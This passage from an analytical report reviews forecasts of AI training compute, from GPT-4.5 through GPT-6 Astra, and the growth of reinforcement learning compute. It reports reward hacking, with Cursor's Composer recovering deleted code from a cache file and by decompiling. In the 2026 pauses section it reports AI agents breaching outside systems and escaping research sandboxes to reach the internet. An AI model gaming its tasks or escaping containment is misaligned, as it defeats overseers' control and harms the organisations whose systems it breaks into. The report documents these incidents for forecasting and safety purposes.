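The example does show why a lab would spend its next dollar on post-training. Epoch AI thinks that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. For the cheaper model, tripling post-training adds $4 million to the cost, while tripling pre-training adds $40 million. But after three triplings, post-training costs $54 million, and a fourth would add $108 million, which is more than the cost of tripling pre-training.

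Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it would have taken too long, even though the result should have been a better model than either. Generating attempts for RL is slower and more expensive with a large model, and so is every experiment needed to get the method working. OpenAI also needed more good post-training data than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5.

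A shortage of chips is another possible reason. According to Transformer, a GPT-5 that followed the old pattern would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, the run would have occupied about 370,000 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, and it needed many of them for experiments and for serving customers. Josh You estimates that the run would have taken about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and he calls using them that way "pretty irresponsible".

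The shortage explains why GPT-5 wasn't a hundred times larger than GPT-4, but not why it was smaller than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had already managed a run of that size with fewer chips. The argument about post-training explains the smaller size better, although it is an outside inference that OpenAI hasn't confirmed. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

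### Forecasts of what would follow

In the same article, published in September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI's next flagship, which it called "GPT-6", would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training compute was tripling so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and that within about a year labs would no longer be able to improve their models cheaply by scaling post-training alone. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI said that a shortage of good pre-training text or of tasks for RL could prove the forecast wrong.

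You made a more specific forecast to Transformer soon afterwards. He didn't expect a new pre-training run of $10^{27}$ FLOP until 2027.

Before GPT-5 came out, an online forum user predicted that a shortage of electricity would make the number of chips used to train the best models grow much more slowly directly after GPT-5. The user assumed that GPT-5 would need 250,000 chips, ten times as many as GPT-4, and about 250 megawatts of power. The largest data centre they had found used 150 megawatts. Another tenfold increase for GPT-6 would need 2.5 gigawatts, and if such a site took four years to build, the number of chips could grow only about 1.8-fold a year. The user put the probability of this slowdown at 33%, then lowered it to 15% after commenters argued that a lab could spread one training run over several data centres, as Google had done for Gemini Ultra.

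### GPT-5.5, a new base with no known size

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that a forthcoming model codenamed Spud was "a new base, as a new pretrain" and that about two years of research had gone into it. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026).

Brockman's statement is good evidence that OpenAI had returned to pre-training, but it doesn't establish whether the new base model was larger than the old one. He mentioned "big model smell", an expression for the way larger models seem to grasp what a user means, which suggests a larger model but gives no size. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas, on Nvidia's GB200 systems. The number of chips and the length of the run are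 still missing.

### How much compute Astra used

More is known about Astra's training run, which OpenAI describes as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

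PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes a similar number from Nvidia's chief executive, but at one point takes it to mean server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million. Those would have several times the computing capacity of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, so Huang must have meant individual GPUs.

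These chips have a nominal speed of about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would deliver

$$10^{5} \times (2.5 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.35 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}\text{ s}) \approx 6.8 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP.}$$

A run of 30 days would come to $2.3 \times 10^{26}$. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took, so it is useful to turn the calculation round and ask how long 100,000 chips would need to match other runs:

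| Run to match | FLOP | Days at 35% utilisation | Days at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, low estimate | $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ | 14 | 25 |
| GPT-4.5, high estimate | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 66 | 116 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 66 | 116 |
| The $10^{27}$ run in You's forecast | $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ | 132 | 231 |

Microsoft AI reported somewhat more than 20% on chips with the same nominal speed, so the last column is plausible. But labs increasingly train in 8-bit arithmetic, which these chips run about twice as fast, and that could halve the times.

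OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest training run settles Epoch AI's forecast. The company knows how much compute Astra and GPT-4.5 used, so its comparison is better evidence than an outside estimate of either. The number of chips alone doesn't settle the forecast, because if OpenAI used 100,000 chips for a month, Astra could have taken less than half the compute of GPT-4.5.

"Largest" in OpenAI's statement might refer only to the number of chips. Even then, at 35% utilisation, Astra would have used less training compute than GPT-4.5 only if its run lasted under 66 days, assuming GPT-4.5 was at the top of its range, or under two weeks if it was at the bottom. On the ordinary reading of the statement, the forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 is *confirmed*.

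It is less clear whether Astra had its own pre-training run or was built on GPT-5.5's base. When Stratechery asked whether it was "a new pre-train", Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions large investments in pre-training, RL and alignment, and in the system card OpenAI lists changes to the composition of the pre-training data among the improvements in alignment. Both suggest a new base. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, a week after the release of GPT-5.5, which implies that OpenAI trained Astra on some text newer than GPT-5.5. But a lab can add recent text to an existing base during mid-training.

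The cutoff also helps in estimating the length of the run, since only 126 days passed between 30 April and Astra's release on 3 September. If all the training took place in that time, 100,000 chips at 35% utilisation would have reached at most $9.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and less after allowing time for testing. This isn't a firm limit, because OpenAI could have started pre-training earlier and added the newest text near the end.

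### What counts as GPT-6, and what counts as training compute

The forecast refers both to OpenAI's "next flagship model" and to "GPT-6", which turned out to be different models. OpenAI released several flagships between GPT-5 and Astra, including GPT-5.5, which had a new base model. If the question resolves on GPT-5.5, the verdict is *undecided*. Brockman said Astra was the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, so GPT-5.5 used at most that many. Its training compute could have been anywhere from well below GPT-4.5's to well above it.

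A name is a poor way to identify a future model because the company chooses the name late and for commercial reasons. On 12 March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was training a model in Abilene that he expected to be the best in the world. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects news about the model, labels it "likely the GPT-6 model". Altman was more likely talking about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI trained in Abilene and released six weeks later. A better question would have been whether OpenAI would release, by the end of 2026, any model whose final training run used more FLOP than GPT-4.5's, because Astra would settle that question whatever it was called.

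Whether training compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 depends even more on what the term includes. Epoch AI counts only the final training run. It thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

A lab might also use a larger model to write training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. If it does, the smaller model's total can never be lower than the larger one's, so GPT-5 would rank above GPT-4.5 if it had learned from GPT-4.5's output. The larger model's training compute would also be counted again for every model that learned from it. Counting only the inference compute used to write the data avoids both problems, and usually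 adds little to the total. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, which is 0.3% of the estimate for GPT-5. The same question arises for Astra, because OpenAI used other models to help supervise its training.

### Back above GPT-4.5, but probably below the trend

Exceeding GPT-4.5's training compute was a fairly easy test for a model released 18 months later. Epoch AI also expected training compute to return to its earlier growth trend, at least for a while. Starting from GPT-4.5, that trend of about fivefold a year, or elevenfold in 18 months, would put a model released in September 2026 at $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 chips would need about 160 days to reach the lower figure and two years to reach the upper one. Astra was probably below the trend, but 8-bit arithmetic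 or many more than 100,000 chips could have brought it up to the lower end, so this part of the forecast is *undecided*.

Growth in OpenAI's training compute has slowed since GPT-4. Leaked data cited by Transformer suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, each a third as fast as an H100, for 90 to 100 days. That comes to about $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at 35% utilisation. A 90-day run for Astra would use 28 times as much compute, whereas two generations at the old rate of 100-fold growth per generation would have meant a 10,000-fold increase.

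You's forecast is also *undecided*, because 2027 hasn't arrived. Astra could have reached $10^{27}$ FLOP only with a long run or low-precision arithmetic. The forecast also covers only pre-training, and some of Astra's compute went into RL.

The forum forecast of a slowdown after GPT-5 is *undecided* as worded, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many chips GPT-5 used. Its author expected GPT-5 to use 250,000 chips, and even Astra seems to have used fewer. Electricity doesn't seem to be the reason, because Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Chip counts have also become a poor measure of a training run's size, as newer chips are faster. Astra's 100,000 chips would do the work of about 750,000 of the A100s that OpenAI used for GPT-4.

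There is little evidence about other labs' large models of 2026. Even at 35% utilisation, Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 would have used only $4.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, far less than any plausible figure for Astra. The only figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a forum commenter's guess of about $10^{27}$ FLOP, which the commenter also gave for GPT-5.5. It was calculated from what 300 megawatts of chips could do in three months with 8-bit arithmetic, so it is an estimate of the compute these companies could have used rather than what they did use.

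Anthropic had enough computing capacity for a training run on Astra's scale. By June 2025, the site that Amazon built for it in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, while Astra's 100,000 chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. A 90-day run on the whole site would have used $8.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, but Anthropic also needs chips for experiments and customers, and it hasn't published the size of its runs.

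### When the labs run out of other people's chips

OpenAI plans a larger cluster. Huang has spoken of 400,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer. If they are the same type as Astra's, they could deliver $2.7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 90 days, four times what the same calculation gives for Astra.

Labs have been able to grow this fast partly because they started with a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity the five largest frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents:

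| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold worldwide, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running, depending on how long installation takes. The five developers therefore used between 38% and 51% of those running. The rest ran social media recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and much else.

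OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's grew about threefold in 2025. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and these growth rates continue. After $t$ years, their share is

$$0.20 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

The two companies' share of the world total doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The date is sensitive to how fast the world total grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed total grew at that rate too, the two companies would reach 80% in three years.

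Some of this concentration is already happening. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. The deal gives Anthropic more compute but doesn't increase the world total.

Once a few labs use most of the chips, their combined compute can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to make four times as much computing power each year as the year before. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029, or roughly 9% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

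This limit applies to a lab's total compute, and the largest training run uses only part of that. Astra's chips were equivalent to about 14% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, and to a smaller share of its capacity by the time of the run. OpenAI could therefore keep enlarging its training runs for a while after growth in its total compute slows, if it is willing to take chips away from experiments and customers.

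## The forecast that reinforcement learning compute would catch up with pre-training

A lab with more chips can use them for pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL) or both. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI forecast that RL compute could match that of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, he argued, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute. His forecast depends on how much RL costs and how many suitable tasks labs can find for it.

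### Learning from scored attempts

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published one of the more detailed accounts of RL. In the method described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model writes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and a grader gives each attempt $i$ a reward $R_i$. The training software then calculates the attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

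$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Suppose the model attempts a programming problem eight times and two of the programs pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average is 0.25, so each passing program has an advantage of 0.75 and each failing one has an advantage of −0.25. The software raises the probability of every token in the passing programs and lowers that of every token in the failing ones, in proportion to the advantage. DeepSeek also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and usually penalises the model for drifting far from a reference version.

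If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is why Microsoft AI trained only on problems that its model solved between 10% and 80% of the time.

A reward for the final result doesn't identify the step that made the difference. In an attempt of several hundred thousand tokens, one bad step gets the same reward as all the good steps around it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran into this problem with its own coding model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool, recovers and finishes the task. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, so Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to respond without the hint as it would with it.

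### Why RL is expensive

When a model trains on every attempt once, generating the attempts accounts for only 2 of the 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, but it usually takes most of the chips' time. The chips process all the tokens of a text in parallel during training, but they have to generate a text one token at a time, and they spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory.

For example, suppose the chips reach 40% of their nominal speed in training but only 5% in generation. Each takes time proportional to its FLOP divided by that speed, so generation takes $2/0.05 = 40$ units and training takes $6/0.4 = 15$. Generation then accounts for 73% of the time, and more if the lab discards some of the attempts.

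The model also gets little feedback for this effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take a million tokens to attempt. A "pass" or "fail" result provides at most one bit of information, and only if both were equally likely beforehand. If the model passes 10% of the time, each attempt provides 0.47 bits on average. In pre-training, every token provides feedback, so the article estimates that RL on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pre-training. That may exaggerate the disadvantage, because learning whether a long program works can be more useful than learning the next word of a web page.

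### Where the tasks come from

Pre-training could begin with text that was already on the web. For RL, a lab needs tasks that its model can sometimes solve, an environment in which to attempt them (such as a copy of a software project) and a reliable grader. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, developers have to construct most of this from scratch. DeepSeek used about 85,000 tasks for the parts of its RL in which the model works with tools:

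| Type of task | Number | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real | model-written |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | real | extracted from existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real | extracted from existing material |
| General tasks | 4,417 | built by a model | model-written |

One of the general tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The plan must also meet budget conditions, for instance that if the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total. Finding a plan that meets every condition is hard, but writing a program to check whether a plan does so is easy.

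To build such a task, a model first collects data on hotels, restaurants and so on, and stores them in a database. It then writes tools for looking things up, along with a simple task, a program that solves the task and another that checks the solution. If the solution fails the check, the model revises the programs until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder in steps. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50 tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and the best closed model 62%.

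*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes building software tasks from real bug reports and the changes that fixed them. A model installs the project and runs its tests. DeepSeek accepts the resulting environment only if the known fix makes at least one failing test pass and doesn't break any others.

As a model improves, fewer of its training tasks remain useful. Cursor found that Composer began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one kind, a model deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rewrite it so that the original tests pass. Composer sometimes cheated, once by recovering the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and once by decompiling Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these cases with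 automated monitoring, but a lab that adds tasks faster than it can check them may use its compute to teach the model to exploit mistakes in the tasks.

### The evidence behind the forecast

The forecast depended on how fast RL compute was growing and how far below the frontier it had started. Epoch AI based the growth rate on a chart that OpenAI showed when it announced its reasoning model o3. The chart implied that OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times the compute of o1, which it had released four months earlier.

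OpenAI didn't say whether this meant RL compute or all training compute. Josh You concluded that it was RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, the mathematics competition. A model with so little compute for its entire training would almost certainly have done worse.

The starting level was harder to establish. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that RL training for DeepSeek-R1, which performed about as well as o1, took $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and cost about $1 million. That is about 20% of the cost of pre-training R1's base model. R1 generated roughly 2 trillion tokens during RL. At 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that gives $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the estimate is at least consistent.

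Two other models had used much less RL compute. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 140,000 H100-hours for RL, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train its original base. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was below 0.01%. But both models had first been trained on the answers of other reasoning models, so they are weak evidence of how much compute it takes to advance the frontier.

Another of You's sources is an essay that Dario Amodei published in January 2025. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions or billions. You points out that the $1 million, which is sometimes taken as the cost of RL for one model, may be only an example, and that Amodei could only guess what other companies spent. Still, the essay suggests that spending on RL was then far below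 the hundreds of millions of dollars that would buy about $10^{26}$ FLOP.

From this, You concluded that RL compute was probably less than three orders of magnitude below the frontier. If it kept growing tenfold every few months while the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, it would catch up "perhaps within a year". He added that this growth might stall if labs ran out of suitable problems, if RL did not work well outside mathematics and code, or if the experiments needed to get it working cost much more than the final run.

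### When the two lines would cross

Let $s$ be RL compute as a share of pre-training compute at the start, and let $g_R$ and $g_P$ be the factors by which RL and pre-training compute grow each year. After $t$ years, the share is $s\,(g_R/g_P)^t$. Setting this equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln g_R - \ln g_P}$$

If RL starts at 1% of pre-training and grows tenfold every four months, then $g_R = 10^3 = 1000$. With $g_P = 4$,

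$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 1000 - \ln 4} = \frac{4.61}{6.91 - 1.39} \approx 0.83 \text{ years,}$$

or ten months. The table gives the number of months for other starting points and growth rates, with pre-training still growing fourfold a year.

| RL as a share of pre-training at the start | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 6 months | Tenfold every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
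| 10% | 4 | 5 | 9 | 30 |
| 1% | 7 | 10 | 17 | 60 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 15 | 26 | 90 |

The forecast depends most on how fast RL compute grows. If a tenfold increase takes a year instead of four months, RL compute catches up with pre-training in five years instead of ten months. The growth rate of pre-training compute has little effect if RL compute grows quickly, but matters more if it grows slowly. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI now gives for frontier training compute, the ten months become ten and a half, while the five years become six years and eight months.

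The forecast's weak point is therefore the growth rate, which You took from a single pair of OpenAI models. The first increase is also easier than later ones. A company that has spent $1 million on RL can find another $9 million in a few weeks, but going from $100 million to $1 billion may require a new data centre.

Catching up can also mean matching either the same model's pre-training compute or that of a frontier pre-training run. R1's RL compute was 20% of what DeepSeek had used to pre-train the model, but only 0.6% of a frontier run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. At tenfold growth every four months, RL would catch up in three and a half months from the first starting point and eleven from the second. The forecast was about frontier runs, but most disclosures since then compare RL only with the same model's pre-training.

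### What developers have disclosed

xAI made the strongest claim, and made it only two months after the forecast. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company announced that it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs for RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute used before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, gives the comparison as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, which had appeared five months earlier. That is close to the growth rate You had assumed.

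According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba made a bolder claim, that Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as any rival model. Ba couldn't have known this, because xAI's rivals hadn't published their figures.

DeepSeek was more cautious in its disclosure. *DeepSeek-V3.2* puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost in its introduction, and gives the same figure for the RL budget in its discussion of results. The second statement is slightly stronger, because post-training includes other work besides RL. "More than 10%" doesn't show that the share had risen since R1, for which Epoch AI had estimated about 20%.

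Cursor said in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (9 February 2026) that it had scaled RL 20-fold on the same base model, and that post-training now exceeded that model's pre-training in compute. In May, it said in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that 85% of compute went to "additional training and RL". That figure isn't RL's share alone, because Cursor also continued pre-training the model before RL.

| Model | Date | What the developer compared | Share or ratio |
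|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | RL with pre-training | "at pretraining scale" |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | RL budget with pre-training cost | more than 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | all post-training with the base model's pre-training | more than 100% |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | continued pre-training and RL with total compute | 85% |

Cursor isn't a frontier lab, and it built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 instead of pre-training its own base. If the other 15% of the compute is Epoch AI's figure of $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for Kimi K2.5, Cursor added about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is nearly six times what Moonshot had used, but about 7% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Cursor and SpaceXAI are now training a much larger model from scratch, which could lower the RL share again. A lab can therefore cross the threshold and later fall back below it by pre-training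 a new base.

None of the four statements gives a number of FLOP, and the unit can change the answer. Take Grok 4, for which Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours and $490 million, mostly from vague statements by xAI. Suppose that half the chip-hours went to RL and that the chips ran at 40% of their nominal speed in pre-training but 10% in RL, where they spend most of their time generating attempts. The two stages would compare like this:

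| | Pre-training | RL | RL as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 123 million hours | 123 million hours | 50% |
| Cost of the chips | $245 million | $245 million | 50% |
| FLOP | $1.8 \times 10^{26}$ | $0.4 \times 10^{26}$ | 20% |

RL would have caught up with pre-training in time and money while using only a quarter as many FLOP. If the lab also pays people to build tasks and graders, RL's share of the money is even higher. The two stages add up to $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, less than half of the $5 \times 10^{26}$ that Epoch AI lists for the same model, so at least one of these inputs must be far from correct.

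The forecast that RL would reach the scale of pre-training within a year is *confirmed* for xAI if we measure compute in chip time and accept the company's own description. If we measure it in FLOP, the forecast is *undecided*. It is also *undecided* for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which haven't published how they split compute between RL and pre-training. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Toby Ord thought that RL compute had not quite caught up with pre-training at any of these three companies but was probably close.

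### Whether progress slowed afterwards

Josh You also suggested that reasoning models might improve more slowly once RL compute had caught up. In results OpenAI and DeepSeek had published, each tenfold increase in RL compute raised scores by roughly the same amount. At the early growth rate, a lab gets three tenfold increases a year. If compute grows only fourfold a year, the lab gets $\log_{10} 4 \approx 0.6$ of a tenfold increase, so RL compute would add about a fifth as much to scores each year.

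Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the cost. If RL takes a share $r$ of pre-training compute, multiplying RL by ten multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds only 9% to the total. At 10%, it adds 82%, and once the two are equal, it multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that RL can then no longer be scaled up without a large increase in total training compute. He estimates from OpenAI's charts that raising the score on AIME from 26% to 88% took about 10,000 times as much RL compute, and that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one generation of GPT to the next. His estimate combines several rules of thumb, and Epoch AI responds in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on RL scaling. Part of the gain may also come from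 the longer answers that RL teaches models to write, which the next section covers.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no slowdown so far. OpenAI's o1 scored about 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 12 points a year between the first two models and 16 between the last two. Three models are too few to establish that progress sped up, and Epoch AI estimates that the best models' scores have risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

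The index can't isolate the effect of RL. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. Later models had new base models, so the gain from RL could have fallen sharply after GPT-5 while better pre-training made up the difference. Labs also improved their data and algorithms, and OpenAI hasn't said when, or whether, its RL compute caught up with pre-training. You wrote only that progress "may" slow, not by how much or when, so no plausible movement of the index could have refuted this part of the forecast. It is *undecided*.

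### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI held back some RL because of security concerns, not a lack of chips, tasks or money. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its research environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

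The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted it on 28 August, after setting stricter requirements for the training environment. The run was for a future version of Astra, but the two-week pause had also affected some training for Astra itself.

Anthropic had similar trouble after its models breached three organisations during tests. It disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

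OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, with some exceptions. It had AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL resumed on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company no longer allows internet access during frontier training.

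By December 2026, OpenAI was doing frontier RL again. It had also released two new models, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed that November in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Their release doesn't show how quickly training recovered, since OpenAI may have done much of the work on them before the September pause. It is less clear when Anthropic brought back each of its environments.

The pauses barely affect the compute trend. The two stops at OpenAI lasted 25 days in total. If training compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI lost all of that time, its compute ends up $1 - 4^{-25/365} \approx 9\%$ below where it would have been. Outside estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two, so nobody could detect the difference. At RL's early growth rate of tenfold every four months, losing the same 25 days would have left compute 38% lower.

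An extrapolation wouldn't have predicted the stops, because its inputs were past growth in compute and the size of the remaining gap. Earlier growth had included no comparable stop. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in early August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. You's list of possible obstacles allowed for "unforeseen problems", but the specific obstacles concerned data, generalisation and cost.

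The growth that You extrapolated also helped create the problem. In pre-training, a model only predicts text, whereas in RL on agent tasks it runs programs and uses tools, sometimes with a connection to other computers. More RL makes the model better at these tasks, and a more capable model is more likely to find a way out of a badly secured environment. A forecaster who extends the compute trend leaves out this effect, which grows with the compute.

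Besides the trend, forecasters could have used labs' policies to assign some probability to a pause in training in any given year. Anthropic, for example, had once committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for it to control, although Axios notes that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026. If a lab pauses for a fraction $f$ of the year, annual growth falls from $g$ to $g^{1-f}$, so a three-month pause would reduce fourfold growth to 2.8-fold.

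Labs may schedule future pauses in RL training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. If labs adopt such a rule, the time between large RL runs will depend partly on how long the documents take to write and review, and buying more chips won't shorten that.

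## Using more inference compute in place of training compute

A lab can also get better results from a model by using more compute on each answer instead of training it further. The lab doesn't have to wait for a new training run, but it pays for the extra compute with every answer. In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that labs would have to rely increasingly on this method because reinforcement learning was becoming too expensive to scale. Epoch AI replied that the cost of any given ability falls so fast that the extra expense may be mostly temporary.

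### Longer answers, more attempts, search and agents

The simplest method is a longer chain of thought, which lets the model work in smaller steps, check a result or start again after a mistake.

A lab can instead run the model many times on the same problem and keep one of the answers. If a program can check whether an answer is right, the lab can test attempts until one passes. Otherwise, it can take a vote and return the most common answer. Voting suits questions with a short final answer, such as a number, but it fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. For example, if 30% of attempts are right and no wrong answer gets more than 20%, a large vote will almost always be right, but if 40% make the same mistake, a larger vote makes the wrong result more likely.

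Search uses the extra compute to evaluate partial solutions. The software proposes several next steps, estimates how promising each one is, and continues mainly from the best. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, does this with board-game moves, using Monte Carlo tree search. Search can drop a bad start early, while separate attempts each have to run to the end. But it needs good estimates for unfinished solutions, which are easier to get for a chess position than for half a proof.

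Several agents can also divide a task. One copy of the model might look for sources while another writes code and a third tests it. This can save time as well as improve the result, because a hundred agents can work at once if the lab has enough chips, whereas a chain of thought a hundred times as long takes about a hundred times as long to finish. The agents lose some of this advantage when they duplicate work or wait for each other.

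### Why a cheap check matters so much

Suppose a model solves a programming problem in a fraction $p$ of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At $p = 0.01$, a single attempt almost always fails, but 100 attempts contain a right answer 63% of the time and 300 attempts 95% of the time.

The lab still has to find the right program among the wrong ones. Generating all 300 programs costs $3 at one cent each, and automatic tests on them cost very little to run. If an expert has to read each program instead, at ten minutes per program and $60 an hour, checking them costs $3,000.

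The check also has to be reliable. If it accepts every right answer but also a fraction $e$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

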